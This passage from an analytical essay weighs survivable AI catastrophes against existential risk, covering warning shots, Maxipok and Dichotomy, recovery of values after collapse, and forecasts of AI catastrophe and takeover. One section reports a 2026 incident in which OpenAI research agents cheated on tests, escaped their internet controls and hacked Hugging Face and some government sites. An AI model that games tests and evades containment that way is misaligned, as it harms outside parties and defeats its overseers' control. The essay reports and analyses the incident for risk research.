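3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that developers shouldn't take such safety measures. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle, because apparently sound reasoning leads to an implausible conclusion, and they consider several ways to avoid it. They don't extend the argument to precautions such as sterilizing surgical instruments, which doesn't make the instruments more dangerous later.

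An optimist can reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that it requires precision, whereas a powerful system can do great damage at random. They add that even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes exceed safety. These are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but not to conclude that a disaster is certain.

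Another reply is that developers can limit the damage from a failure. If someone fixes handles to the cliff, the climber may fall from higher up but catch one on the way down. The philosophers accept that the handles could be a good idea, and they don't object to ordinary protections such as antiviral drugs, unless these encourage people to build powerful AI faster. But they doubt that such measures could contain the worst failures.

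The most damaging objection is that the argument covers only the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and that only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger, but it also makes the world better. The philosophers agree about this case, but reply that in reality the destruction of the village might lead to better security in the town.

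That reply depends on people learning from the earlier disaster. A climber with broken bones has to stop climbing, but an AI failure that kills 10,000 people stops AI development only if people decide to stop it. Suppose that with safety measures, developers avoid case D but have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe later. Without the measures, case D happens, and an existential catastrophe follows unless people stop because of case D. Leaving out the measures then lowers existential risk only if the chance that people stop is above 50%.

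### When a disaster works as a warning

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable event that leads people to reduce a larger risk. Governments often find it easier to respond to an actual failure than to regulate a predicted danger, so an AI disaster might make strict rules possible for the first time.

For a survived AI disaster to lower later existential risk, it has to come while there is still time to act, and it has to shock people who may have grown used to smaller incidents. They have to believe that AI caused it, and the shock has to turn them against dangerous AI development. Someone also has to have a workable policy ready. If these five conditions were independent and each had a 70% chance of being met, all five would be met only 17% of the time. They probably aren't independent, since a government that had prepared for an AI disaster would be more likely both to recognize one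 and to have a policy ready. Preparation could therefore raise the odds considerably.

In Case A, investigators might be unable to trace the catastrophe to AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and they don't know where the 1918 influenza began. A virus designed with AI might look like any other. The best evidence could be a record of someone's conversations with a chatbot, which the company running the chatbot might have deleted or might prefer to hide.

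Even if people did blame AI, they might want more of it. Doctors would probably be using AI to develop treatments. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine AI companies arguing that the attack makes it urgent to build better AI to defend against pandemics. If the attacker had tricked a model into helping, the companies could also say that a smarter model would have noticed.

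A cyberattack on infrastructure could be easier to trace, but the public reaction might not match the danger. In 2021, criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company. The company then shut its pipeline, and the White House responded to the shortages and panic buying that followed. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it.

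Yudkowsky and Soares use the COVID-19 pandemic as their main evidence that a huge shock can fail to change policy. Biosecurity experts had long warned about experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The pandemic killed millions of people, and scientists couldn't rule out a laboratory leak. A ban on the riskiest experiments would have affected few researchers. Yet most of this research was still continuing around the world in August 2025, and the subject had become more politically divisive.

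They also doubt that AI developers could learn from a disaster as engineers do. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced its probable causes because they understood every part of the spacecraft. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. Developers don't understand AI systems nearly as well, so they tend to train away bad behavior without finding its cause.

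They do think a warning could work if people were ready for it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster in the same way. But the example suggests that a shock can give power to whoever has a plan, good or bad.

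Beckstead adds that people tend to learn narrow lessons. Advocates of better pandemic protection often cite the 1918 influenza, but it did little to prepare the world for nuclear weapons. Case A might therefore lead to better vaccines and stricter laboratories without reducing the danger from a superintelligence. Suppose humanity faces a 20% existential risk, of which pandemics make up a fifth. If the response to case A halved the risk from pandemics, the total would fall only to 18%, and $s$ would be 1.025.

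### The Hugging Face incident

In 2026, AI companies got a warning from an incident that killed nobody. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The company had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Groups of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

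OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. The agents were mainly trying to cheat on difficult test questions by finding answers elsewhere, and no person had told them to attack Hugging Face. They took some private data, but OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its own customers' data. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, conducted an independent investigation. They and OpenAI published reports on the same day in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*).

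Other cases came to light over the following weeks, and Ortutay (2026) lists several from September in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*. Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a public health statistics website in June, though the government said the agent had reached no personal information. OpenAI found that its agents had used US government websites in unexpected ways, without any sign of a break-in. Transluce, an AI research lab, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, notes reports of similar behavior by other leading companies' systems, with one account putting the total in the tens of thousands of incidents.

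OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot." It paused some training of its newest models, put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, moved staff to safety work, and tightened its monitoring and controls on internet access. By late August, some of the paused work was slowly resuming. In September, after the discoveries about government websites, the company announced that it would pause training of its most advanced models. Two days later, it delayed the release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns.

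These were costly steps, and the incident clearly contributed to them. But OpenAI says it also added the new safeguards because its upcoming models were more capable, so it might have adopted some of them even without the incident.

Governments responded mostly by investigating. According to Dempsey, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI in August to preserve its records and said the company might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. Alabama and California later issued subpoenas. Dempsey thinks much of the whirlwind of lawsuits, bills and task forces "may be churn" but that some could have real force. One US bill would let the Department of Homeland Security slow or shut down a model that had escaped control, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*.

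The incident met some of the conditions for a warning better than a pandemic would. OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, and developers already knew of useful responses, such as better monitoring. Opposition to AI development was less certain. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted companies to report such attacks publicly but didn't endorse the shutdown bill. *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in September he argued existing cybersecurity laws were probably enough. An attack may not create much demand for a new regulator if even its victim doesn't want one.

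People also disagreed about what the incident meant. Ortutay notes that some critics blamed ordinary security failures at the companies. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about a rogue AI pushes regulators toward the wrong solutions. Both explanations could be partly right, but they lead to different policies. Better security would make a repeat less likely but do little to slow the development of more capable systems.

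The weeks before the break-in are also evidence that a company may respond to a warning with only a narrow repair. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team closed the weakness it knew about and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. The managers handling the problem didn't know how far the agents had already evaded their limits. Within about a week of the outage, agents had broken into Hugging Face.

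Companies may also not notice or disclose future failures, which would prevent outsiders from learning from them. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that European law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but might not cover later ones. The break-in at the Australian health website happened in June and became public only in September.

None of this shows how people would react to an AI disaster that killed millions. More deaths would draw more attention, but they could also bring panic, retaliation and a weaker government. After case B, there might be no government left to pass a law, and people who rebuilt industry centuries later might know the war only as a story. So $s$ is probably below 1 for case B. For case A it could be on either side of 1, though a value below 1 seems more likely because the conditions for a successful warning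 are hard to meet.

### Why a useful warning doesn't justify a disaster

A disaster lowers existential risk only if its value as a warning outweighs the damage it does. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. If the pandemic in case A works as a warning, for example by leading to better protection against pandemics, the chance rises to 82%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 77% because the world is weaker. The pandemic therefore reduces existential risk only if it works as a warning more than 60% of the time. If it works only 17% of the time, the overall chance falls to about 78%, which gives the pandemic a weight of almost 0.03, not counting the deaths.

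With more optimistic estimates, the weight could be negative, and someone who cared only about existential risk would have to call the pandemic better than no pandemic. But governments and developers have better options than either one. They can disclose near misses, pay outside researchers to look for dangerous behavior and write emergency policies in advance. Beckstead calls a disaster an "extremely high price" for making society more willing to prepare for a worse one.

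A developer also has a reason to be too hopeful. If it gave case A a weight of −0.01, a 10% chance of killing 500 million people would offset a tenth of a percentage point of existential risk in its budget. The developer could then make an unsafe project look safer by predicting that others would react wisely to the deaths. It could not test that prediction before the disaster, or reverse the disaster if the prediction was wrong.

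## Whether a catastrophe could make the long-run future worse without ending it

Survivors could rebuild, avoid every later existential catastrophe and still end up with a worse civilization than the one they lost. Outcome-based accounting leaves out this loss, but the weight formula includes it through $q$, the value of the future after recovery divided by its value without the disaster.

Including $q$ can even change the sign of the weight. Suppose that countries responded to case A, the AI-assisted pandemic, by forming the strong world government from *Beyond Existential Risk*, which MacAskill wrote with Guive Assadi. That government removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes the future 5% less valuable, so $s$ would be 1/0.99, or about 1.01, and the pandemic's weight would be

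$$w=1-(1.01\times 0.95)\approx 0.04$$

Under outcome-based accounting the weight would be −0.01, so the pandemic would look like a slight gain in safety. But if the government made the future only half a percent less valuable, the government would be worth having, and the weight would be negative under both methods.

### Beckstead's objection and Bostrom's reply

*A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (Beckstead, 2013) describes the world's development as a set of graphs of wealth, happiness, science, culture and so on over time. A trajectory change is a lasting shift in those graphs. An existential catastrophe is an extreme example, but there are milder ones. Without Thomas Edison, someone else would eventually have invented the light bulb, so Edison mostly changed the timing. The US Constitution, by contrast, could easily have been different, and it is now hard to change.

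Beckstead accepts that the far future matters most, but denies that we should therefore work only on existential risk. Bostrom had argued that reducing this risk matters more than speeding up progress or helping people today. That comparison leaves out other lasting changes, such as better values or political systems.

Bostrom replied by email that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes, because the term includes getting permanently stuck in a radically worse state. He thought the concept was most useful if likely futures were either very good or very bad, and suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would eventually "asymptote to the optimal track". But he conceded that global values and coordination might vary by degrees, and that the value of the future might vary with them. He also warned against weakening the principle until it became "do what is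 best", which is probably correct but gives no guidance.

### Three defenses of Dichotomy

MacAskill and Assadi turn Bostrom's remark into a precise claim, which they call Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, possible futures cluster around two levels of value, one near zero and one very high, and nothing people do can move the future into the gap between them. If this is true, $q$ is always close to 1, because a recovered civilization would either reach the high cluster or suffer an existential catastrophe, which $s$ already covers.

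One defense is that decent societies improve until they are nearly ideal, so a civilization good enough to achieve 1% of the best possible value would go on to achieve 90%. MacAskill and Assadi reply with the example of an immortal dictator who controls the world. The dictator might learn what is morally right and not care, or avoid learning it for fear of being persuaded.

A more careful version of this defense relies on wealth. Suppose a person's preferences have the form

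$$U=f(x)+g(y)$$

where $x$ is what they spend on themselves and $y$ is what they spend on moral goals. Each extra unit of $x$ adds less than the one before, while $g$ keeps rising at a steady rate. Once people are rich enough, they will spend nearly everything extra on moral goals, even if they care about morality only a little. But some selfish desires don't fade with wealth, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to collect star systems as other people collect stamps. People can also have mistaken moral goals, and might fill the galaxy with temples to their favorite god. A catastrophe could therefore do lasting harm by changing which moral goals people have when they become that rich.

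Another defense is that value has a ceiling, which most surviving civilizations would come close to. For example, the value of an outcome might be

$$V=f\left(\sum_i v_i\right)$$

where $v_i$ is the well-being of person $i$ and $f$ always rises but never passes some limit. This idea has intuitive appeal. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion happy, free people on a restored Earth or beyond it. They would not give up that future for a 0.1% chance of an even better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

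The ceiling has to be at the right height, though. If it is too high, many futures will fall well short of it, and if it is so low that the world is already near it, the long-run future can add little. Believing in the ceiling would also barely change someone's choices if the universe contains many alien civilizations. Humanity could then make only a small difference to the total value, and over such a small range, a curve is almost a straight line.

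The most serious problem for the view that there is a limit to how good the future can be is suffering. A future full of torment seems about ten times as bad if it is ten times as large, so there is no obvious limit to how bad the future can be. Humanity could reach roughly $10^{22}$ star systems, so the worst possible future could be more than $10^{22}$ times as bad as the best one is good. Even a tiny chance of that future would make humanity's survival bad on average. The view would then imply that we should prefer extinction, which is the opposite of Maxipok.

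The remaining defense is that the best use of resources might be so good that almost everything else is worthless in comparison. MacAskill and Assadi call the ideal product "valorium". For someone who values only pleasure, it would be whatever produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. Their precise definition requires other likely uses with positive value to be worth, on average, less than a thousandth as much as the best ones.

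The evidence about the range of human pleasure is mixed. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations of light, sound and weight grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, which suggests a narrower range. MacAskill and Assadi also doubt that people would give up ten years as good as the best moments of their lives for a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience. They remain undecided, partly because humans did not evolve to be happy and other beings might be capable of much more happiness.

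### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if valorium exists, different groups might control different parts of space. If half the resources go to people who use them perfectly and half to people who waste them, the future achieves half its potential value. A catastrophe that reduced the first group's share from 50% to 48% would have a $q$ of 0.96. MacAskill and Assadi consider the possibility of such a division a strong argument against Dichotomy, because the split could fall anywhere between the extremes.

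One reader replied that a division among a vast number of groups could support Dichotomy instead, because the good and bad groups would average out and the total would be much the same in most futures. This is a good reply if each group's values develop independently. But a worldwide catastrophe could make many groups less tolerant or less cooperative at once, and averaging would not remove a shared change.

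The other general argument against Dichotomy is that people who are unsure whether it is true should average over the possibilities, which usually include many intermediate futures. For example, someone might be 80% confident in Dichotomy but think that case A would make the future 5% worse if Dichotomy is false. If equal value is at stake either way, the expected loss is 1%. That gives the pandemic a weight of 0.01, which makes the earlier choice between systems X and Y a tie.

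The assumption of equal stakes could be wrong. If the best futures would be far better in the worlds where Dichotomy is true, those worlds should dominate the average. MacAskill and Assadi answer that there is no agreed way to compare value between moral theories. Some methods do give more weight to theories on which the best futures are a thousand times better than ordinary ones, but they give even more weight to theories on which the best futures are a hundred thousand times better, and so on without limit.

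### How a temporary change could become permanent

The effects of a catastrophe could also fade with time. Wars and dictatorships that seem momentous today might make no difference in a million years. MacAskill and Assadi call this view persistence skepticism and point out that it would not justify Maxipok. If only extinction has permanent effects, the goal should be the survival of the civilization humans started. An AI that replaced humanity would continue that civilization, so there would be no long-term reason to prevent an AI takeover.

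One argument against persistence skepticism, the view that only extinction has predictable effects on the very long run, is that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could enforce a constitution indefinitely because, unlike human officials, it could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and check its current goals against the originals. Space settlement could also cause lock-in if star systems are easier to defend than to attack, because the first groups to arrive could keep their territory forever.

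A fairly short disruption could then have permanent consequences. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator who takes power for ten years and uses them to secure another twenty. If AGI arrives during those twenty years, the dictator can use it to stay in power for good. One reader doubted that an AGI with fixed goals would keep the world the same, because it would continue to learn, and new evidence could change how it interpreted those goals.

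MacAskill and Assadi suggest working on "grand challenges", which they define as events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. The pandemic risk from system Y would just meet that threshold if case A had a weight of 0.01, because a 10% chance of losing 1% of the future's value is an expected loss of 0.1%.

### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Even if Dichotomy is false, Maxipok could still be a good rule of thumb, partly because rival governments can agree not to destroy the world without agreeing on what a good future would be. They would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent.

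Maxipok also doesn't depend on the strict form of Dichotomy. One reader suggested the weaker claim that most things people could lock in that would predictably make the future worse would leave it less than 10% as good as it could have been. These outcomes would themselves be existential catastrophes. A world split evenly between wise and wasteful groups would be an exception, but such exceptions might be rare enough for Maxipok to remain useful.

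This defense supports outcome-based accounting but not event-based accounting. If small changes in values can lead to nearly worthless futures, a pandemic that damages values makes an existential catastrophe more likely. The damage lowers $s$ instead of $q$, but it still belongs in the risk budget.

Another objection is that nobody knows how to steer the distant future. Beckstead noted in 2013 that no one could have predicted the lasting effects of the life of Jesus. He concluded that people who want to improve the world's trajectory should consider broad measures, such as better education and political systems, because these don't depend on precise forecasts.

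The objection is weaker against counting a catastrophe's harm to the future. A developer setting a risk budget needs to know only whether a disaster would make the future better or worse on average, not how to improve civilization. If nobody could predict even that, the gains and losses might cancel out, and $q$ would be close to 1.

### MacAskill's two-factor model

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, estimates how much room there is for the future to improve. He approximates its value as

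$$S\times F$$

where $S$ is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century and $F$ is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid one. He measures $F$ as a share of the value of the best feasible future, which is roughly what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well.

MacAskill illustrates the model with an $S$ of 80% and an $F$ of 10%, which are close to his own views. The future is then worth 8% of the best feasible one. Eliminating existential risk would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising $F$ from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating existential risk.

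These figures describe the size of the two problems, not how much progress anyone can make on them. In a supplement to the essays, MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell estimate that work on improving the future given survival is 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on survival, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable. They treat the two factors as roughly canceling out and concede that if their case fails, tractability is probably the reason.

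When $F$ is low, the same absolute damage is proportionally larger. If a pandemic lowers $F$ by one percentage point, $q$ is 0.9 if $F$ starts at 10% but about 0.99 if it starts at 90%. A low $F$ also leaves more room for a disaster to improve the future by accident. In theory, $q$ could reach 10 if $F$ starts at 10%, but it can't exceed about 1.1 if $F$ starts at 90%. MacAskill's pessimism about the default future therefore makes it more important to know which way a catastrophe would push values and institutions.

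A disaster would also be evidence that the world was in poor shape beforehand. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run, with an $F$ of 19% and a 2% existential risk, or badly run, with an $F$ of 1% and a 38% risk. If people learned that they had only just prevented an existential catastrophe, they should be 95% sure that their world is badly run and lower their estimate of $F$ from 10% to 1.9%. Case A might be similar evidence of bad management, but $q$ should include only the damage the pandemic causes, not the faults it reveals.

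### Whether values would be worse after a collapse

Beckstead gives a historical reason to expect worse values after a catastrophe. In the last few centuries, many societies have abolished slavery, adopted democracy, accepted religious differences and moved toward equality for women. He knows of no other period with comparable progress, and nobody fully understands what caused it. A catastrophe that struck the most open societies hardest could stall this progress or shift power toward authoritarian governments. As culture becomes more global, one set of bad values may also spread everywhere more easily.

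MacAskill similarly thinks that the world is more democratic than we should expect it to be if history were rerun. Survivors of a catastrophe that destroyed today's democracies might therefore not replace them. He also expects people to be less cooperative, trusting, impartial and open-minded after a catastrophe. For example, he notes that confidence in vaccines seems to have fallen because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

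OscarD, an Effective Altruism Forum contributor, argues in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* (2026) that these conclusions are too hasty. OscarD considers a war that starts shortly before superintelligence arrives and leads to a nuclear winter, leaving fewer than a billion people alive. This is very close to case B, the AI-triggered war that kills 90% of people.

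A nuclear war would badly damage the United States and Europe, but also China and Russia. The places likely to suffer least include Australia, New Zealand and southern South America, which are unusually democratic. Democracies might therefore make up a larger share of the surviving world than they do today. This is a good reply to the claim that a nuclear war would destroy democracies disproportionately, but it doesn't apply to a pandemic, which could spread in a quite different pattern. It also doesn't show that a democracy would stay democratic through years of famine and mass migration.

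OscarD also asks how often democracy has appeared independently. The AI model Claude compiled a list of 74 major civilizations and scored how democratic each was and how much earlier democracies had influenced it. After checking the borderline cases, OscarD counted about four independent origins: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois and Tlaxcala, in what is now Mexico. If each new society had a 4-in-74 chance of becoming a democracy, the chance of at least one democracy among 36 independent societies would be about 86%. OscarD calls this weak evidence, because the scores are rough and it is hard to tell which origins were independent.

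One democracy among 36 societies would make little difference unless it became powerful. OscarD thinks it might, because inclusive political institutions seem to support long-run economic growth. The first society to rebuild industry would then probably be a democracy. But according to a summary of the same theory in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), governments that exploit their people can also produce growth while their economies are far behind the best available technology. Survivors with old machines and textbooks would be in that position, so a dictatorship might rebuild just as quickly as a democracy by copying what earlier people had invented.

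OscarD is more persuasive about cooperation. Ruthless people might do best at first by looting, but within a few years, communities that worked together would probably outlast them. Survivors would also remember much about the old world, including that slavery was wrong and that people had once chosen their governments. These memories could last decades or centuries, though perhaps not the thousands of years a slow recovery might take.

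OscarD agrees with MacAskill that the recovered world would probably be less democratic than today's, and expects values to slip back somewhat toward the historical average. But OscarD thinks the recovered world would be about as good overall as today's, and that other writers have been too confident that it would be worse.

*Odds of recovering values after collapse?* (Aldred, 2022), a forum post, asks readers to imagine 100 worlds like ours in which 90% of people die and the survivors eventually regain modern technology. It then asks in how many of these worlds the survivors would have worse, similar or better values. Three readers, Jack_S, Charles Guthmann and Sharmake, gave estimates. The last column of the table shows the value of $q$ that would follow if worse values made the future 10% worse and better values made it 10% better.

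| Forecaster | Worse | Similar | Better | Value of $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldred | 50 | 20 | 30 | 0.98 |
| Jack_S | 45 | 0 | 55 | 1.01 |
| Charles Guthmann | 33 | 33 | 33 | 1.00 |
| Sharmake | 69 | 30 | 1 | 0.93 |

The forecasts are guesses, and Guthmann said he had almost no idea. The 10% figure is invented too, and changing it matters as much as changing the forecasts. If the losses were twice as large as the gains, $q$ would be below 1 for all four.

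Jack_S compared rebuilding civilization after a catastrophe to rolling dice again. If today's values are about average for a civilization at this stage, survivors who remembered some of them would start ahead of the people of 1000 BC and might end up with better values than ours. If humanity has instead been unusually lucky, for example in avoiding centuries of worldwide dictatorship, rebuilding would probably produce worse values. David Manheim saw no reason to think that humanity had been especially lucky. He expected most modern values to survive if fewer than 99% of people died, but worried that some norms might never recover.

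Case A would be less of a random reset, because institutions would survive it. One of Beckstead's readers pointed out that the Black Death helped end serfdom in Western Europe by making workers scarce, though it came too early to show whether modern social progress would survive a similar shock. The same reader noted that the First World War had immense effects even though it killed a much smaller share of humanity than the plague did, and that it arguably led to the Second. The political consequences of a disaster may depend more on whom people blame than on how many die.

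### When AI could lock in the damage

David Denkenberger, who supplied one set of inputs for Arepo's calculator, replied to OscarD that eventual recovery might not be enough. A weakened world could be more vulnerable to a global totalitarian government that made itself permanent. Even a temporary decline in values could influence the goals people gave to AGI, and the AGI could lock those goals in.

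The second danger depends on timing. After case B, people might need centuries to rebuild the industry that advanced AI requires, which would give their values time to recover. After case A, AI companies would still exist, and they might build AGI while people were still frightened and hostile. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AGI locks in the world's values during this period, and that this would make the future 4% worse. The pandemic then has a $q$ of 0.98. If nothing else changes, its weight is 0.02, and system X becomes the better choice.

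This makes $q$ sensitive to forecasts about AI. Someone who expects AGI within a few years should worry more about brief disruptions to politics and trust than someone who expects it in a century.

### Tomasik's suffering-focused analysis

All these estimates assume that the future is good on average. Some people doubt this because they give so much priority to preventing suffering. The most extreme are negative utilitarians, who aim only to reduce suffering. They might welcome anything that made space settlement less likely, because a civilization spread across the galaxy could contain astronomical amounts of suffering.

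In a 2013 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik argued that even negative utilitarians might have reason to oppose catastrophes, because most would leave survivors and many would make war more likely. Tomasik noted that countries had usually developed nuclear weapons because of international conflicts, and expected conflict to cause a similar race to build AGI. The winner might then ignore everyone else's interests, including those of powerless beings that could suffer inside its computers. Tomasik guessed that such a future could be worse than a cautious and cooperative one by 10%, 100% or even 1,000%.

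Tomasik's essay also describes ways a disaster might help. People who have been through severe hardship sometimes care more about suffering, and a common threat can make rivals cooperate. In a 1954 experiment at a summer camp, two hostile groups of boys cooperated once they had to solve a shared problem. A rebuilt civilization with less oil might also be more democratic if oil wealth encourages authoritarian rule, as some political scientists think and others dispute. Overall, Tomasik thought catastrophes would probably do more harm than good.

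Tomasik's argument supports preventing disasters but not helping humanity recover from them. Shelters and space colonies would do little to prevent the political damage, and would make it more likely that people survived to spread suffering into space. Someone who accepts weighted accounting because they value the future would want recovery to be likely. People who hold these two views can therefore support the same limits on AI but disagree about what to do if those limits fail.

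In July 2015, Tomasik added a note saying that he had become less hopeful about the argument because some threats, such as malicious biotechnology, had a significant chance of killing everyone compared with their chance of only causing chaos. The essay cites a 2008 survey whose median estimates were a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill more than a billion people and a 2% chance that one would cause extinction. For a negative utilitarian, the future suffering that extinction would prevent could outweigh the harm from the more likely wars. Tomasik therefore stopped supporting efforts to reduce existential risks other than those from AGI. He treated AGI differently because most AGIs that killed humanity would probably settle space themselves and spread suffering there.

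The weight formula can't represent the view that the expected future is bad. It divides the loss from a catastrophe by the loss from an existential one, but on this view an existential catastrophe causes no loss. Positive and negative weights therefore don't mean what they do in an ordinary risk budget.

Tomasik nevertheless wrote that people should never support a catastrophe, even if they came to believe it would improve the long-run future, because many others care deeply about preventing the immediate harm and working against them would be unwise and ineffective. Tomasik recommended looking for improvements that people with different values could all accept, such as better international cooperation on AGI.

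## Whether AI is an exception

Beckstead's case for a dual focus depends on survivable catastrophes being much more likely than extinction, and AI was the one threat for which he doubted this. He thought AI might be about as likely to cause extinction (such as through a very powerful system with the wrong goals) as a lesser disaster (such as through people using AI to disrupt world politics). If so, the break-even weight would be close to 1.

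AI might be exceptional in two other ways. The AI that caused a disaster could keep attacking the survivors, or AI could settle humanity's future before a slow recovery could affect it.

### Forecasts of AI catastrophe and AI extinction

Beckstead gave no probabilities for AI, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict rare and distant events, later collected some. From June to October 2022 it ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast disasters up to the year 2100. About half were experts, and the rest were "superforecasters," people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. They worked in teams and could win money for persuading others. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar give these medians:

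| Threat and forecasters | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |

AI is an exception by these figures, but only in degree. Extinction's share of the risk is about ten times as large for AI as for nuclear, but an AI catastrophe would still probably leave survivors.

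Subtracting the experts' 3% median for extinction from their 12% median for catastrophe gives only a rough estimate of the chance they saw of a survivable AI catastrophe. Suppose three forecasters put catastrophe at 1%, 5% and 20%, and extinction at 0%, 4% and 1%. The medians are 5% and 1%, a difference of 4 points. But the forecasters' own figures for a survivable catastrophe are 1%, 1% and 19%, with a median of 1%.

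Subtraction gives a rough break-even weight of 0.33 for the experts' AI figures and about 0.2 for the superforecasters', compared with 0.02 for nuclear weapons. At the weight of 0.125 from the earlier worked example, survivable AI catastrophes would add about 1.1 percentage points to the experts' 3%, which is enough to matter but not to dominate the total.

The share is also larger for later dates. The experts' median forecasts were 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030 and 0.02% for extinction, a share of 6%. By 2050 the share was 22%. The superforecasters' share rose from 1% by 2030 to 4% by 2050 and 18% by 2100. This makes sense if early AI can help people kill on a huge scale but can't defeat humanity by itself. The change could come sooner than these dates imply, because AI has advanced much faster than the superforecasters expected. Their median date for an AI winning a gold medal at the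 International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and it happened in 2025.

Of the four hypothetical cases, only case B, the AI-triggered war, would count as a catastrophe in the tournament. Case A, the AI-assisted pandemic, kills about 6% of humanity, which is below the threshold. Case C, permanent AI control with few deaths, counts as neither a catastrophe nor an extinction. Including disasters like case A would lower the break-even weight, and including takeovers like case C would raise it, perhaps by a lot. A reader of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* pointed out that Samotsvety, a group of 13 forecasters, had put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. A risk that large would outweigh a 9% chance of survivable catastrophes at any weight up to 1.

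Forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus make AI look more exceptional. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* reports that in September 2023 the forecasts were 6.16% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 3.39% for one causing near-extinction. Near-extinction therefore made up 55% of the AI catastrophe risk, compared with 2% for nuclear war. But near-extinction meant that at least 95% of people died within 25 years, which could leave 400 million alive. Humanity might well recover from that, so part of the 3.39% belongs with the survivable disasters.

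Metaculus, in its *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), also asked whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will kill at least 95% of people. The crowd's forecast was 30% at one time and 65% at another. The first figure gives a break-even weight of 0.43, and the second gives about 1.9, which almost no survivable disaster could reach. Whether Beckstead's exception holds therefore depends on which forecast is used.

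None of these numbers is very reliable. When the institute published the tournament's results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), a reader noticed that members of the public estimated the risk of extinction to be about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's participants, but nobody had measured it. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

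A median can also obscure a split between two groups of forecasters. For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics in 2023. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%.

The institute has since set up a regular panel of experts and superforecasters. Its survey of May and June 2026, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), used the same 10% threshold but separated slow from rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

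| Experts' median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The published highlights include no separate forecast for extinction, so they don't update the 2022 shares. They suggest that AI would dominate the survivable risks as well as the existential ones. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI.

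### Misuse, accidents and takeover

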